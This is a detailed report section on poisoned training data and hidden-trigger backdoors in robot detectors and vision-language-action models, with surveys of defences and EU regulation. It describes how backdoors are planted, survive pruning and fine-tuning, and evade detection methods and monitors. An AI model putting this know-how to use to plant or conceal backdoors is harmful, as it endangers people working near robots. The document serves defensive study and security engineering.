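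Products also differ from research models in ways that outsiders can't see. An attacker usually designs a pattern using a public model, and the pattern may fail on the unknown model in the car, as camouflage clothing did on some detectors. A product may also combine the camera with radar, lidar or a stored map. But suppliers and anyone who has obtained a copy of the model don't need to guess what is inside the product, so these failures are weak evidence about attacks by insiders.

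### Poisoning as protest

Some artists poison their own pictures to discourage AI companies from using them without permission. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an image that people hardly notice. A model trained on enough of these images learns to confuse one concept with another, such as dogs with cats. In 2023, its developers reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, in laboratory tests where they trained the model on images they had prepared.

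In 2026 a wider "poison AI" movement began urging people to publish false or corrupted material so that future models would learn from it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives no example of this making a commercial model worse, and reports that companies filter and review their data before training.

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, but all of them trained the model to respond to the same phrase in the same way. Thousands of protesters who each invent a different falsehood would probably have much less effect. A coordinated group using one tool on one subject would be a more serious threat. According to TechRadar, specialised systems, such as those in hospitals and banks, often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The same may be true of a detector trained on pictures from a few warehouses.

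### No confirmed injury through a robot's categories

As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have injured someone by changing how a robot classifies people. The cases in Tempe, Goseong and Minab had no known attacker, and the GEEKCon hackers did not change the robot's categories.

Claims about military systems are no more specific. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, writes that adversaries are trying to compromise the data used in defence AI, but it names no incident, and the article promotes a paid conference on the subject. Armed forces would have reason to keep a successful attack secret, so such claims are hard to confirm or dismiss.

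One explanation for the absence of such cases is that attackers have had little to gain. Spammers wanted their messages delivered, companies wanted recommendations, and the Pravda network spreads a government's views. None of them would benefit from a robot that mistakes a worker for a pallet. Saboteurs or people with a grudge might, but they can often do more damage by taking control of the robot. Attackers have also had few opportunities, because many industrial robots work behind fences and relatively few mobile robots operate among the public.

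Weak reporting is another explanation. Outsiders learned of the attempts on Gmail because someone who worked on its defences described them, and the detailed allegations about ByteDance appeared two years after the events. The log from the Tempe crash became public because a federal agency investigated. Without such an investigation, an injury caused by a poisoned detector would probably be recorded as a malfunction.

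A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If n such injuries had occurred, and each had an independent chance d of somebody recognising the cause and publishing it, the probability of seeing no reports would be

P(no reports) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is assumed to be 10%, ten injuries would leave no public trace 35% of the time, and thirty would leave none 4% of the time. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that these attacks are uncommon, but weak evidence that none has happened. It also does not show how often an attack would succeed if someone tried. A robot with a corrupted detector might have stopped in time because a separate laser scanner registered an obstacle, leaving its operator with no injury to report.

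## Detecting poisoned data and models with hidden triggers

People can rarely tell from an injury that someone tampered with a robot's data, so developers and operators need to test for tampering directly. They can test the data before training, the trained model before it goes into a robot, and the robot's inputs and plans while it works. Many of these tests began as defences for image classifiers, which give each picture one label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that many of these defences work less well or fail on object detectors. The main methods designed for vision-language-action models (VLAs) date from 2026.

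### Checking the training data

A label audit compares each annotation with a model's prediction. In a common version, the developer splits the data into five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to label the fifth, then repeats this for each of the other parts. A person reviews the annotations for which a model confidently predicted a different label. This catches random mistakes and crude label flipping.

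A label audit that trains a model on four-fifths of the data and uses it to check the rest can fail against a backdoor. If 100 people in the same garment are labeled "pallet", as in the earlier warehouse example, about 80 of them will be in the training data, and the model may then confirm the false label on the other 20. A model trained on separate, trusted images avoids this problem. But no label audit will expose an attack that leaves the labels correct, such as Parsons and Li's attack on lidar detectors.

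Outlier tests examine what a network has learned instead of the labels. Two well-known ones, activation clustering and spectral signatures, date from 2018. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data and records, for each example, the vector h of activations in one of the last layers. Activation clustering splits each class's vectors into two groups and flags the class if one group is small and clearly separate. The spectral method finds the direction v in which a class varies most and gives each example a score:

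τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

Here μ is the average vector of the class. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

Whether poisoned examples stand out depends on how many there are. If they make up a share ε of a class and the trigger shifts their vectors by an average distance D, the variance in that direction grows from σ² to

σ² + ε(1 − ε)D²

With D = 10σ, a poisoned share of 1% roughly doubles the variance, but a share of 0.1% raises it by only a tenth. Ordinary differences, such as whether people face the camera, may then cause more variance than the trigger does, and v will point in their direction. The test could also remove clean images of a rare group, such as wheelchair users, and make the detector worse at recognising them.

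Disappearance attacks cause a further problem for detectors. People without annotations have no vectors in the "person" class, so the test would have to search the background too.

### How many poisoned examples a vote can tolerate

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. In deep partition aggregation, the developer divides the training data into k slices that share no examples and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each image to a slice based only on its content, so adding one image does not move any others. The models then vote on each new input.

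Suppose that with clean data, class A would get n_A votes and the runner-up, class B, would get n_B. One poisoned example is in one slice, so it can corrupt one model and change one vote. At worst, that vote moves from A to B, which cuts A's lead by two. After r poisoned examples, the lead is still at least

(n_A − n_B) − 2r

A wins as long as this number is above zero, so the vote tolerates

r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − 1) / 2⌋

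poisoned examples, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 1,000 models look at a worker, and 720 vote for "person", 200 for "pallet" and 80 for other classes. The lead is 520, so the vote tolerates 259 poisoned examples. In the worst case, "person" then wins by 461 votes to 459, while one more poisoned example could produce a tie. If the attacker replaces images instead of adding them, each replacement can affect two slices, and the number falls to 129.

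The guarantee holds for any trigger, even one nobody has thought of, but each model learns from only a small part of the data. The attack with the fewest poisoned images, TransCAB, used 20 in a training set of 14,041. Tolerating 20 added images takes a lead of at least 41 votes. With 50 models, 46 votes for "person" would be enough, but each model would have only about 280 images to learn from. Zhao and colleagues needed about 1,060 false labels among 118,287 images for a stable effect. Tolerating that many would take at least 2,121 models, all in agreement, each trained on about 56 images, and a detector trained from scratch on so few would be useless.

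The guarantee also covers only one label for one input. A detector returns a list of boxes, so voting would first require matching the boxes that different models drew around the same person. A VLA returns numbers instead of classes, hundreds of times per task, and the corrupted models would have to be outvoted at every step.

A more basic obstacle is that if the base model a developer downloads has a backdoor, every voter fine-tuned from it may inherit that backdoor, however carefully the developer has divided the fine-tuning data. Speed is another problem. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 0.1 seconds per query for OpenVLA, so querying 1,000 such models one after another would take about 100 seconds, and querying them all at once would need 1,000 times the hardware.

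### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A company that buys a model can't audit its training data but can search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes a classifier and some clean images. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign other images to that class:

minimise L(f((1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here p is the patch's pattern, m sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, ‖m‖₁ is the total coverage and λ sets the penalty for large patches. A backdoor gives the classifier a shortcut to one class, so a much smaller patch is enough to make it choose that class. If 19 classes need patches of 90 to 110 pixels and "pallet" needs only 12 pixels, the method flags "pallet". According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the method works for patch triggers but can miss triggers spread over the whole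 image.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that Neural Cleanse and similar defences assume one label per image, which is not true of detectors. In a detector, the search for a trigger has to cover every class and the trigger's position relative to each object, and allow for boxes that disappear. Researchers have adapted these searches to detectors with some success. The best ones had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds of tests on object detectors, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) on a US government research programme. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

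Across the whole programme, trigger searches performed acceptably in just over half of the rounds. They need a lot of computing time, and they work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. This makes it harder to detect attacks like that of Zhao and colleagues, whose trigger was a person's position relative to a common object rather than an unusual patch.

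*Isolate Trigger* (2025) explains that most such tests deliberately raise too many alarms, because missing a backdoor is worse than suspecting a clean class. This is sensible before deployment, when a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), attackers can adapt their backdoors to evade detection methods they know about.

### Removing a backdoor can remove the skill

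Pruning is the classic way to repair a model with a backdoor. The developer runs the model on clean data and deletes the neurons that are rarely active, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Developers often then fine-tune the pruned model.

Guo and colleagues tested pruning against their backdoor, whose trigger is a robot arm's starting position. They removed up to 10% of the neurons. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time at every pruning level, while the arm got worse at its normal tasks. They also compressed the camera images to half their quality, in case this destroyed the trigger. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time, because the trigger is not in the image, and the arm's performance on normal tasks again fell, this time sharply.

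Fu and colleagues pruned a model containing the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues had designed to survive fine-tuning. Before pruning, the simulated robot completed 97.6% of its normal tasks in one set, but afterwards it failed all 500. In three shorter tests on other task sets, it completed 43%, 1% and 0%. Failing every task would count as a perfect defence under a measure that includes only the drop caused by the trigger, because the trigger couldn't make the robot perform any worse.

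A gentler repair compares the suspect model with a clean original and resets the parts that differ most. When Fu and colleagues reset 20% of the parts, the models kept most of their normal performance, but the backdoors still worked. With BadVLA, the trigger reduced the normal success rate by 99.9%. With Zhou and colleagues' attack, the reduction averaged 60% and ranged from 21% to 99% depending on the set of tasks.

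Detectors are also hard to repair. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, but in most cases the disappearance attack still worked more than 40% of the time. In January 2026 they knew of no removal method that worked on every type of detector. In May, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) described a more thorough repair, which searches for image changes that cause errors and trains the detector to resist them. In tests on two detectors with five kinds of trigger, disappearance attacks succeeded less than 50% of the time in every case, and normal accuracy stayed stable. This is progress, but the repaired detectors are still unsafe because they may miss nearly half of the people carrying a trigger.

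The best removal results for VLAs come from *TMT* (2026). Its method uses the corrupted model π as its own teacher, since the model still behaves well without the trigger. The software shows it a normal scene o, records its action, and trains a copy π′ to choose the same action both in that scene and in the same scene with the trigger, õ:

L = ‖π′(o) − π(o)‖² + ‖π′(õ) − π(o)‖²

In simulation, task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for three attacks, and success without it fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the defender must be able to reproduce the trigger to create the paired scenes, so the method is a way to clean a model after someone has discovered the attack.

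### An entropy test for object detectors

A robot can also check its detector's output while it works, when the trigger may actually be in view. Detector Cleanse, the method of Chan and colleagues, tests each predicted box separately. It blends pieces of 100 other objects into the box, one at a time, and records the probabilities that the detector then assigns to the classes. From these it calculates the average entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

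H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. If the detector assigns 80% to one class and 20% to another, H is about 0.50 with natural logarithms. At 99% and 1%, H is about 0.06.

Foreign material makes a clean detector's predictions less certain. A trigger that forces a class keeps the predictions certain despite the foreign material, so H is unusually low. A trigger that makes an object disappear weakens the prediction of the correct class, so H is unusually high. The test flags an image if any box has an H outside m ± Δ. Chan and colleagues set m to 0.51 using only clean examples and tried several values of Δ on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images. The table gives the share of poisoned images missed, followed by the share of clean images flagged.

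| Effect of the trigger | Δ = 0.25 | Δ = 0.30 | Δ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 2.7% / 9.8% | 4.1% / 4.9% | 6.3% / 2.4% |
| Local misclassification | 4.9% / 10.1% | 6.2% / 5.2% | 7.5% / 2.3% |
| Disappearance | 6.3% / 10.2% | 7.7% / 5.0% | 9.0% / 2.4% |

A wider range produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The true error rates may be twice as high as these, because the overall accuracy that Chan and colleagues report equals 100% minus both rates. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, that is correct only if each rate is a share of all 1,000 images, rather than of the 500 clean or 500 poisoned ones. Even so, the test did much better than STRIP, an older method that also disturbs the input but was designed for classifiers. When Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to detectors and allowed 5% false alarms, it missed at least 30% of poisoned images.

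Detector Cleanse was tested on one type of detector, with a small digital pattern as the trigger. The method relies on the trigger being small and strong enough to dominate whatever else is in the box. A trigger that depends on the arrangement of a person and an object might not behave this way. The 100 extra classifications per box also take time, and a robot in a crowded corridor may have dozens of boxes to test in every image.

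### Monitoring a VLA from the inside

Monitors built for VLAs read the model's internal activations instead of bounding boxes or class probabilities, so a company that rents a model over the internet may not be able to use them.

TrustVLA, the monitor of Fu and colleagues, divides the camera image into 256 patches. For every patch and every layer of the network, it converts the activations into scores for the V possible output tokens, adds them up as total evidence S and computes an uncertainty:

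U = V / (S + V)

In a normal scene, U varies from patch to patch. When the trigger is in view, U becomes low and nearly uniform in the later layers, as though one signal outweighed the rest of the scene. TrustVLA combines several such signs into a risk score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set from clean runs. It then covers small groups of patches, at most 16 at a time, until the score returns to normal, and fills in the covered area from its surroundings. If covering small areas doesn't bring the score back to normal, the robot is supposed to stop.

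*TMT* describes a monitor of the same name with two parts, both trained on runs without a trigger. One learns what the vectors entering the network normally look like. The other predicts how a layer will change them and scores the error:

s = (1 / Kd) · Σ ‖gᵢ − Δᵢ‖²

Here gᵢ is the predicted change to vector i, Δᵢ is the actual change, d is the length of each vector, and the sum is over the K vectors with the largest errors. Either part can trigger a detection.

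The table shows results for BadVLA, for the backdoor by Zhou and colleagues, and for two others. GoBA uses an object to redirect the robot to a goal the attacker chose, and DropVLA makes the gripper open. A query is one request to the model, which returns a short series of movements. All but one of the tests took place in simulation.

| Monitor | Tested by | Attack | Attacked runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Average delay |
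|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA | Fu and colleagues | BadVLA | 99.5% | 0% | Not reported |
| TrustVLA | Fu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| TrustVLA | *TMT* | GoBA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 12.1 queries |
| TrustVLA | *TMT* | DropVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | Not reported |
| TMT | *TMT* | BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | None |
| TMT | *TMT* | GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 queries |
| TMT | *TMT* | DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 queries |
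| TMT | *TMT* | GoBA, real arm | 100% | 0% | Not reported |

TrustVLA detected BadVLA attacks almost perfectly, but on GoBA it flagged clean runs more often than attacked ones. These retests come from a paper proposing a rival method, and TrustVLA had to be adapted to that paper's set-up, so the true gap may be smaller. A plausible reason for the gap is that BadVLA throws the whole movement off course, whereas under GoBA the robot competently reaches for, grasps and carries the wrong object.

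The TMT monitor's results were for tasks it had not seen during training, a harder and more realistic test. Its success depended almost entirely on the part that predicts changes between layers. Without that part, it would have detected 0.6% of GoBA runs instead of 83.4%. The part monitors only one layer, which the software selects after confirming a first attack on a familiar task, so the results apply to a robot on which one attack has already been detected.

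The monitor flags DropVLA almost six queries after the trigger appears, and by then the gripper may already have dropped what it was holding. On the real arm, the monitor caught every attack without false alarms, but so did a much simpler monitor that uses only the robot's joint positions, so that test was probably easy.

TrustVLA adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to each query in clean runs and an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds in attacked runs. In attacked runs it searches for the trigger in only 3% to 8% of queries, so each search must take roughly 0.4 seconds. An arm that kept moving at half a metre per second would travel 20 centimetres in that time.

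### Repairing the image before the robot acts

In simulation, filling in the suspicious area restored most of the robot's skill. With BadVLA's trigger in view, the success rate rose from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the set of tasks. Fu and colleagues also tried this on a real arm, running each of two tasks 30 times. With the trigger present, the arm completed each task once without TrustVLA. With TrustVLA, it completed them 15 and 24 times, compared with 17 and 28 times when there was no trigger.

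Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, went further and rebuilt the image from its visual tokens, the vectors that represent its patches. Their method, Bera, first measures how far each token b is from the tokens of successful clean runs:

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

Here μ is the average clean token and Σ describes how clean tokens vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. Bera then selects the unusual tokens that also receive high attention in the network's deeper layers. It erases the image patches corresponding to those tokens, and a separate network redraws them from the rest of the image.

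The researchers tested this on real robots with two VLAs and four tasks: grasping a can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. The backdoor made the robots perform dangerous movements, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table. Bera cut attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%, and normal performance fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. With Bera, the robot running one of the models completed its proper task in 74% of triggered trials on average, and the attack still succeeded in about 8%. In the remaining trials, the robot apparently neither completed its task nor carried out the attack.

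Bera worked less well against a bottle cap that looked natural in the scene than against two more conspicuous triggers. Bera and TrustVLA look for triggers only in the image, so neither would be expected to stop a backdoor that responds to a word or to the arm's starting position. Guo and colleagues found that Semantic Shield, another defence aimed at images, lowered the success rate of their starting-position attack only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

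### Checking each step of a plan

*PROTEA* (2026) describes a program that checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. The program first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene. It then goes through the plan step by step, tracking the state of each remaining object. At each step, a language model receives the proposed action, the valid actions, the updated scene and the earlier steps, and classifies the action as malicious or not.

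The record matters because a harmful plan can consist of individually harmless steps. Suppose a robot puts a metal fork in a bowl, covers the bowl, puts it in a microwave and starts the microwave. The last step looks normal, and only the record shows that the bowl contains a fork. A checker that reads the whole plan at once could also work this out, but it would have to keep track of every object in a long plan and a cluttered room. PROTEA's developers built simpler versions of this kind for comparison, along with HarmPlan, a collection of harmless and malicious plans.

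PROTEA could catch MuTRAP's plan to cut a hand, but probably not if a category flip had labelled the hand "apple". It also can't check a VLA that turns images directly into movements, because there is no written plan to read.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means

A false alarm rate that sounds low can be unworkable on a robot that makes thousands of decisions a day. If a robot makes 5,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, that is 50 false alarms, or about one every ten minutes. A fleet of 100 such robots would produce 5,000 false alarms per shift.

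Nearly all of the alarms would be false, because triggers are rare. If a trigger is present in a share π of decisions, and the monitor flags a share d of those and a share f of the clean ones, the probability that an alarm is real is

P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a trigger appears once in 100,000 decisions, or about once every 20 working days, and the monitor catches 99% of triggers. If the false alarm rate f is 1%, the probability P that an alarm is real is about 0.1%. The operator would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

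The published false-alarm rates use different units, so they have to be converted before they can be compared. Detector Cleanse's rate is per image. At one image per second, an eight-hour shift produces 28,800 images, so a 5% rate would mean 1,440 false alarms. The rates for the VLA monitors are per run. If a robot performs 200 tasks a day, the TMT monitor's 8.6% rate in the GoBA test would mean about 17 interrupted tasks.

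If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Fu and colleagues had none in 2,000 clean runs for each attack, so the rate could be up to 0.15%, or about one false alarm every three days at 200 tasks a day. The TMT monitor's test on the real arm apparently included 60 clean runs, so the rate there could be up to 5%, or ten false alarms a day. Either rate could be higher in new surroundings.

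The robot could wait for two alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 50 a day to one every two days. But consecutive camera images are very similar, so whatever causes one false alarm will often cause the next. Waiting also delays the response to a real attack and makes the attack easier to miss. If the checks were independent, a monitor that catches 83% of triggers at each check would catch only 69% twice in a row.

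The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the robot responds to them. Slowing down for a second look takes a few seconds, so a busy warehouse might accept 50 a day. If every alarm stops the robot until an engineer inspects it, staff will be tempted to switch the monitor off. Uber also had its software delay emergency braking because the company feared false alarms.

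## Protecting data and models from tampering

Checking whether a file has changed is much easier than judging whether a model is behaving suspiciously. Comparing two hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, almost never raises a false alarm. But the comparison detects only changes made after someone recorded the first hash, so developers also have to control who supplies the data and who can edit it.

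### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one label in the file from "person" to "pallet" produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same code.

A hash stored beside the file offers little protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this because only the holder of a private key can create it. The supplier uses that key to calculate s = Sign(k_private, H(file)). Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the recipient accepts the file only if Verify(k_public, H(file), s) succeeds.

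Suppose a company buys 10,000 labelled warehouse images. Before the supplier signs the dataset, a dishonest annotator there relabels 100 workers wearing the same garment as "pallet". After the supplier signs it, an intruder at the company changes one more label. The company's signature check fails because of the intruder's change, so the company restores the supplier's copy. The restored copy passes the check because the annotator's false labels were already in the file when the supplier signed it, and the company trains its detector on all 100 of them.

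A signed model can contain a backdoor for the same reason. A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is the newest version, so an attacker could install old software with a known flaw. A robot can prevent this by refusing lower version numbers. If the maker needs to restore older software after a bad update, it can sign that software again under a higher number.

### Protecting the training data

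A provenance record lists who took each picture, who labelled it and which programs later changed it. If an annotator turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find all of that person's labels and retrain the model without them. Annotators should be able to edit only the images assigned to them, and a second person should approve any later corrections.

Having two annotators label each person would stop many attacks by annotators. Suppose the 10,000 images show 12,000 people, and software sends each person to two of 50 annotators at random. If only one annotator is dishonest, an honest colleague will contradict every false label. If two annotators work together, the chance that both receive a given person is 1 in 1,225. They would share about ten people in the whole dataset, few of them wearing the right garment. Labelling everyone twice would double the work.

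Web data can change after it has been selected for a dataset. Many large image datasets consist of captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that some of these addresses were on expired domains. Anyone who bought such a domain could supply different pictures to everyone who downloaded them later. They estimated that US$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

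If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for each picture, downloaders can detect when a picture has been swapped and discard the replacement. The US standards institute NIST recommends this check in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks. However, websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash but not what the picture shows, so a strict check also discards many harmless pictures.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that hashes cannot stop. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Someone who can predict when a program will copy an article can insert false text just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep it even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. A hash of the snapshot would not reveal the tampering, because the false text was already there when the hash was computed. Waiting before copying recent edits gives editors time to remove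 false ones.

### Protecting the robot's software

A robot maker should sign the weights, class list, thresholds and planner rules as one package. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal swapped class names. Separate signatures would let an intruder combine the current weights with a validly signed class list from an older model, in which the same numbers stood for different classes.

Verified start-up, also called secure boot, begins with code and a public key stored where ordinary software cannot overwrite them. This code checks the next program's signature before starting it, and each program then checks the next, up to the operating system. The detector is protected only if the last program in the chain also checks the model package.

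This check runs before the robot starts work, so it misses a bit that someone flips in memory later. The robot could hash the loaded weights again at intervals. Hashing a model with seven billion 16-bit weights (14 gigabytes) would take seven seconds at two gigabytes per second.

Messages between components need protection too, because an intruder on the robot's internal network could change "person" to "box" on the way to the planner. The sender can attach a code calculated from a secret key k, a counter n and the message m:

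t = MAC(k, n ‖ m)

Here ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The planner, which has the same key, recalculates the code t and rejects the message if the result differs or if the counter n is not higher than before. The counter stops an intruder from replaying an old "path clear" message. An intruder could also block messages, so the robot should slow down or stop when they fail to arrive. ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, offers authenticated messages, but developers have to switch them on. The code confirms that a message came from the detector, but the detector may still be wrong.

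A log helps engineers find out when a file changed. An intruder with full control of the robot could rewrite the log, so the robot should send copies elsewhere and link each entry e to the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, changing an old entry changes every later hash, so the hashes no longer match copies kept elsewhere. Comparing file hashes also reveals changes that don't show in file dates, such as those alleged in the ByteDance case. With a reliable log, an operator can tell which earlier version is safe to restore.

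### Protecting maps and memories that have to change

A maker cannot sign a semantic map in advance, because the robot changes the map as it works. But the maker can sign the class hierarchy and make it read-only, because the robot never needs to change a link such as "a worker is a kind of person" during a shift.

The robot can sign the remaining map entries as it writes them. The signatures reveal edits by an intruder who lacks the key, but they don't stop an attacker who uses a sticker to cause a false label, because the robot's own software would write and sign that label.

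A source tag records where an entry came from: the sensor or teammate, the detector version, the time, and any earlier entries used to create it. If a detector version proves faulty, an engineer can delete all the labels it produced and everything derived from them. Tags also prevent double counting, so if three robots repeat a fourth robot's sighting, the map still has only one observation. Huang, Liu and colleagues found in simulated robot teams that checking where claims come from helps but is not enough.

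Entries can also expire. One method reduces a label's confidence c with age t:

c(t) = c₀ · 2^(−t/T)

Here c₀ is the starting confidence and T is its half-life. If T is ten minutes, the confidence of a "box" label that starts at 0.90 falls below 0.50 after about eight and a half minutes. The entry should then become "unknown" rather than disappear, because a patient may still be lying in a bed that the robot has not looked at for an hour.

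The robot should also take a second look before it grips, pushes or lifts something, as Iranmanesh and Liu propose for grasping. If each second look takes three seconds and the robot picks up 200 objects a day, this adds ten minutes a day.

A robot's map should make the label "person" easy to add but hard to replace. For example, changing "person" to an object label could require agreement between two different sensors or confirmation by a member of staff. Some mannequins and posters of people would then stay on the map as people. An attacker could also put up such a poster to keep a robot out of a corridor, but this is usually less dangerous than letting the robot treat a person as cargo.

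### Official guidance

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends most of the measures for fixed data described here. Its advice includes tracking where data came from, checking hashes during storage and transport, signing approved changes and restricting access. It also covers attacks that use expired domains or edits timed to precede a snapshot. The guidance is voluntary and applies to AI systems in general, so it gives no rules for a robot's map or for labels that identify people.

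NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary. It classifies attacks by their goal, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's knowledge and access. A robot maker can use it to check which attackers its defences don't cover. Signed updates, for example, don't stop a bystander from wearing a shirt printed with a pattern that fools the robot's vision system.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will make some of these measures compulsory from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) starts to apply. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires makers to identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate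 or not. If the detector's software is critical, the machine would have to collect evidence of a change such as raising the detector's threshold for people from 0.50 to 0.90.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. It prohibits hazardous changes to settings or rules, including those a machine generates while learning. A map entry that labels a person "box" might not count as a setting or rule. The section also requires a five-year log of interventions and safety software versions. The log is only for showing compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so the public might never learn of an attack recorded in it.

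How well data and models are protected depends largely on which parts the maker considers critical. The Regulation defines a safety function, such as stopping when someone comes near, as a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. If a laser scanner stops the robot for any obstacle, the maker could argue that the camera's person detector only improves how the robot behaves around people and isn't a safety function. The detector's files might then get no special protection.

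The Regulation excludes most road vehicles, military and police machines, many household appliances, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It probably would not cover a car like the one in Tempe.

Industry associations have tried to delay the cybersecurity rules. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) asks for section 1.1.9 and the logging rule to start on 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, starts to apply. An earlier version also sought a delay of at least 24 months for independent checks of AI safety functions, but the associations dropped that request without explanation, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

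The request appears to have failed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment, left the date unchanged, and the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP gave the same date that August in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with poisoned training data. As reproduced by activeMind.legal, it requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and calls for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

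The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 15 takes effect for other high-risk products on the same date, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* notes, so the move itself does not give machine makers a later deadline. Medical devices were not moved, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), so a care robot that counts as one could still face both sets of rules.

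| Date | What applies to robots within the scope of each law |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers report serious security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

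The reporting duty covers industrial machines that people can control or monitor remotely, according to Lider's *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje*. Makers must notify the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of an incident and send more detail within 72 hours. Reporting could reveal attacks that would otherwise be mistaken for malfunctions, if somebody recognises the tampering.

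The AI requirements may apply to few robots. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the AI must affect safety and the machine must belong to a category subject to third-party assessment. A machine in such a category still counts if its maker can avoid the assessment by following approved standards. The government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

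Safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour" always need outside assessment. This phrase is not in the Regulation's list of definitions. A detector that learned from data but no longer changes after delivery might therefore not fall into the strictest category, even though its training data could have contained a backdoor.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the decision to move machinery, arguing that workers' lives increasingly depend on functions performed by AI. Until the new requirements arrive, the Machinery Regulation has no rule specifically on data poisoning, but its general rules still apply. A maker could argue that section 1.1.9 covers only files in the finished machine, but the maker must also ensure that errors in the control system's logic do not create hazards, however those errors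 arose.

### EN 50742

A planned European standard, EN 50742, explains how to meet the rule on corruption. Makers identify the parts whose corruption would affect safety, estimate how easily an attacker could reach them, and then choose one of four security levels. These range from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3, for the most serious threats. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the standard also covers signed software, verified start-up, secure updates and readable logs. If the safety controller detects corrupted data, the machine must go into a safe state. Makers that already follow IEC 62443, a set of standards for industrial cybersecurity, can use that instead of the new standard's method.

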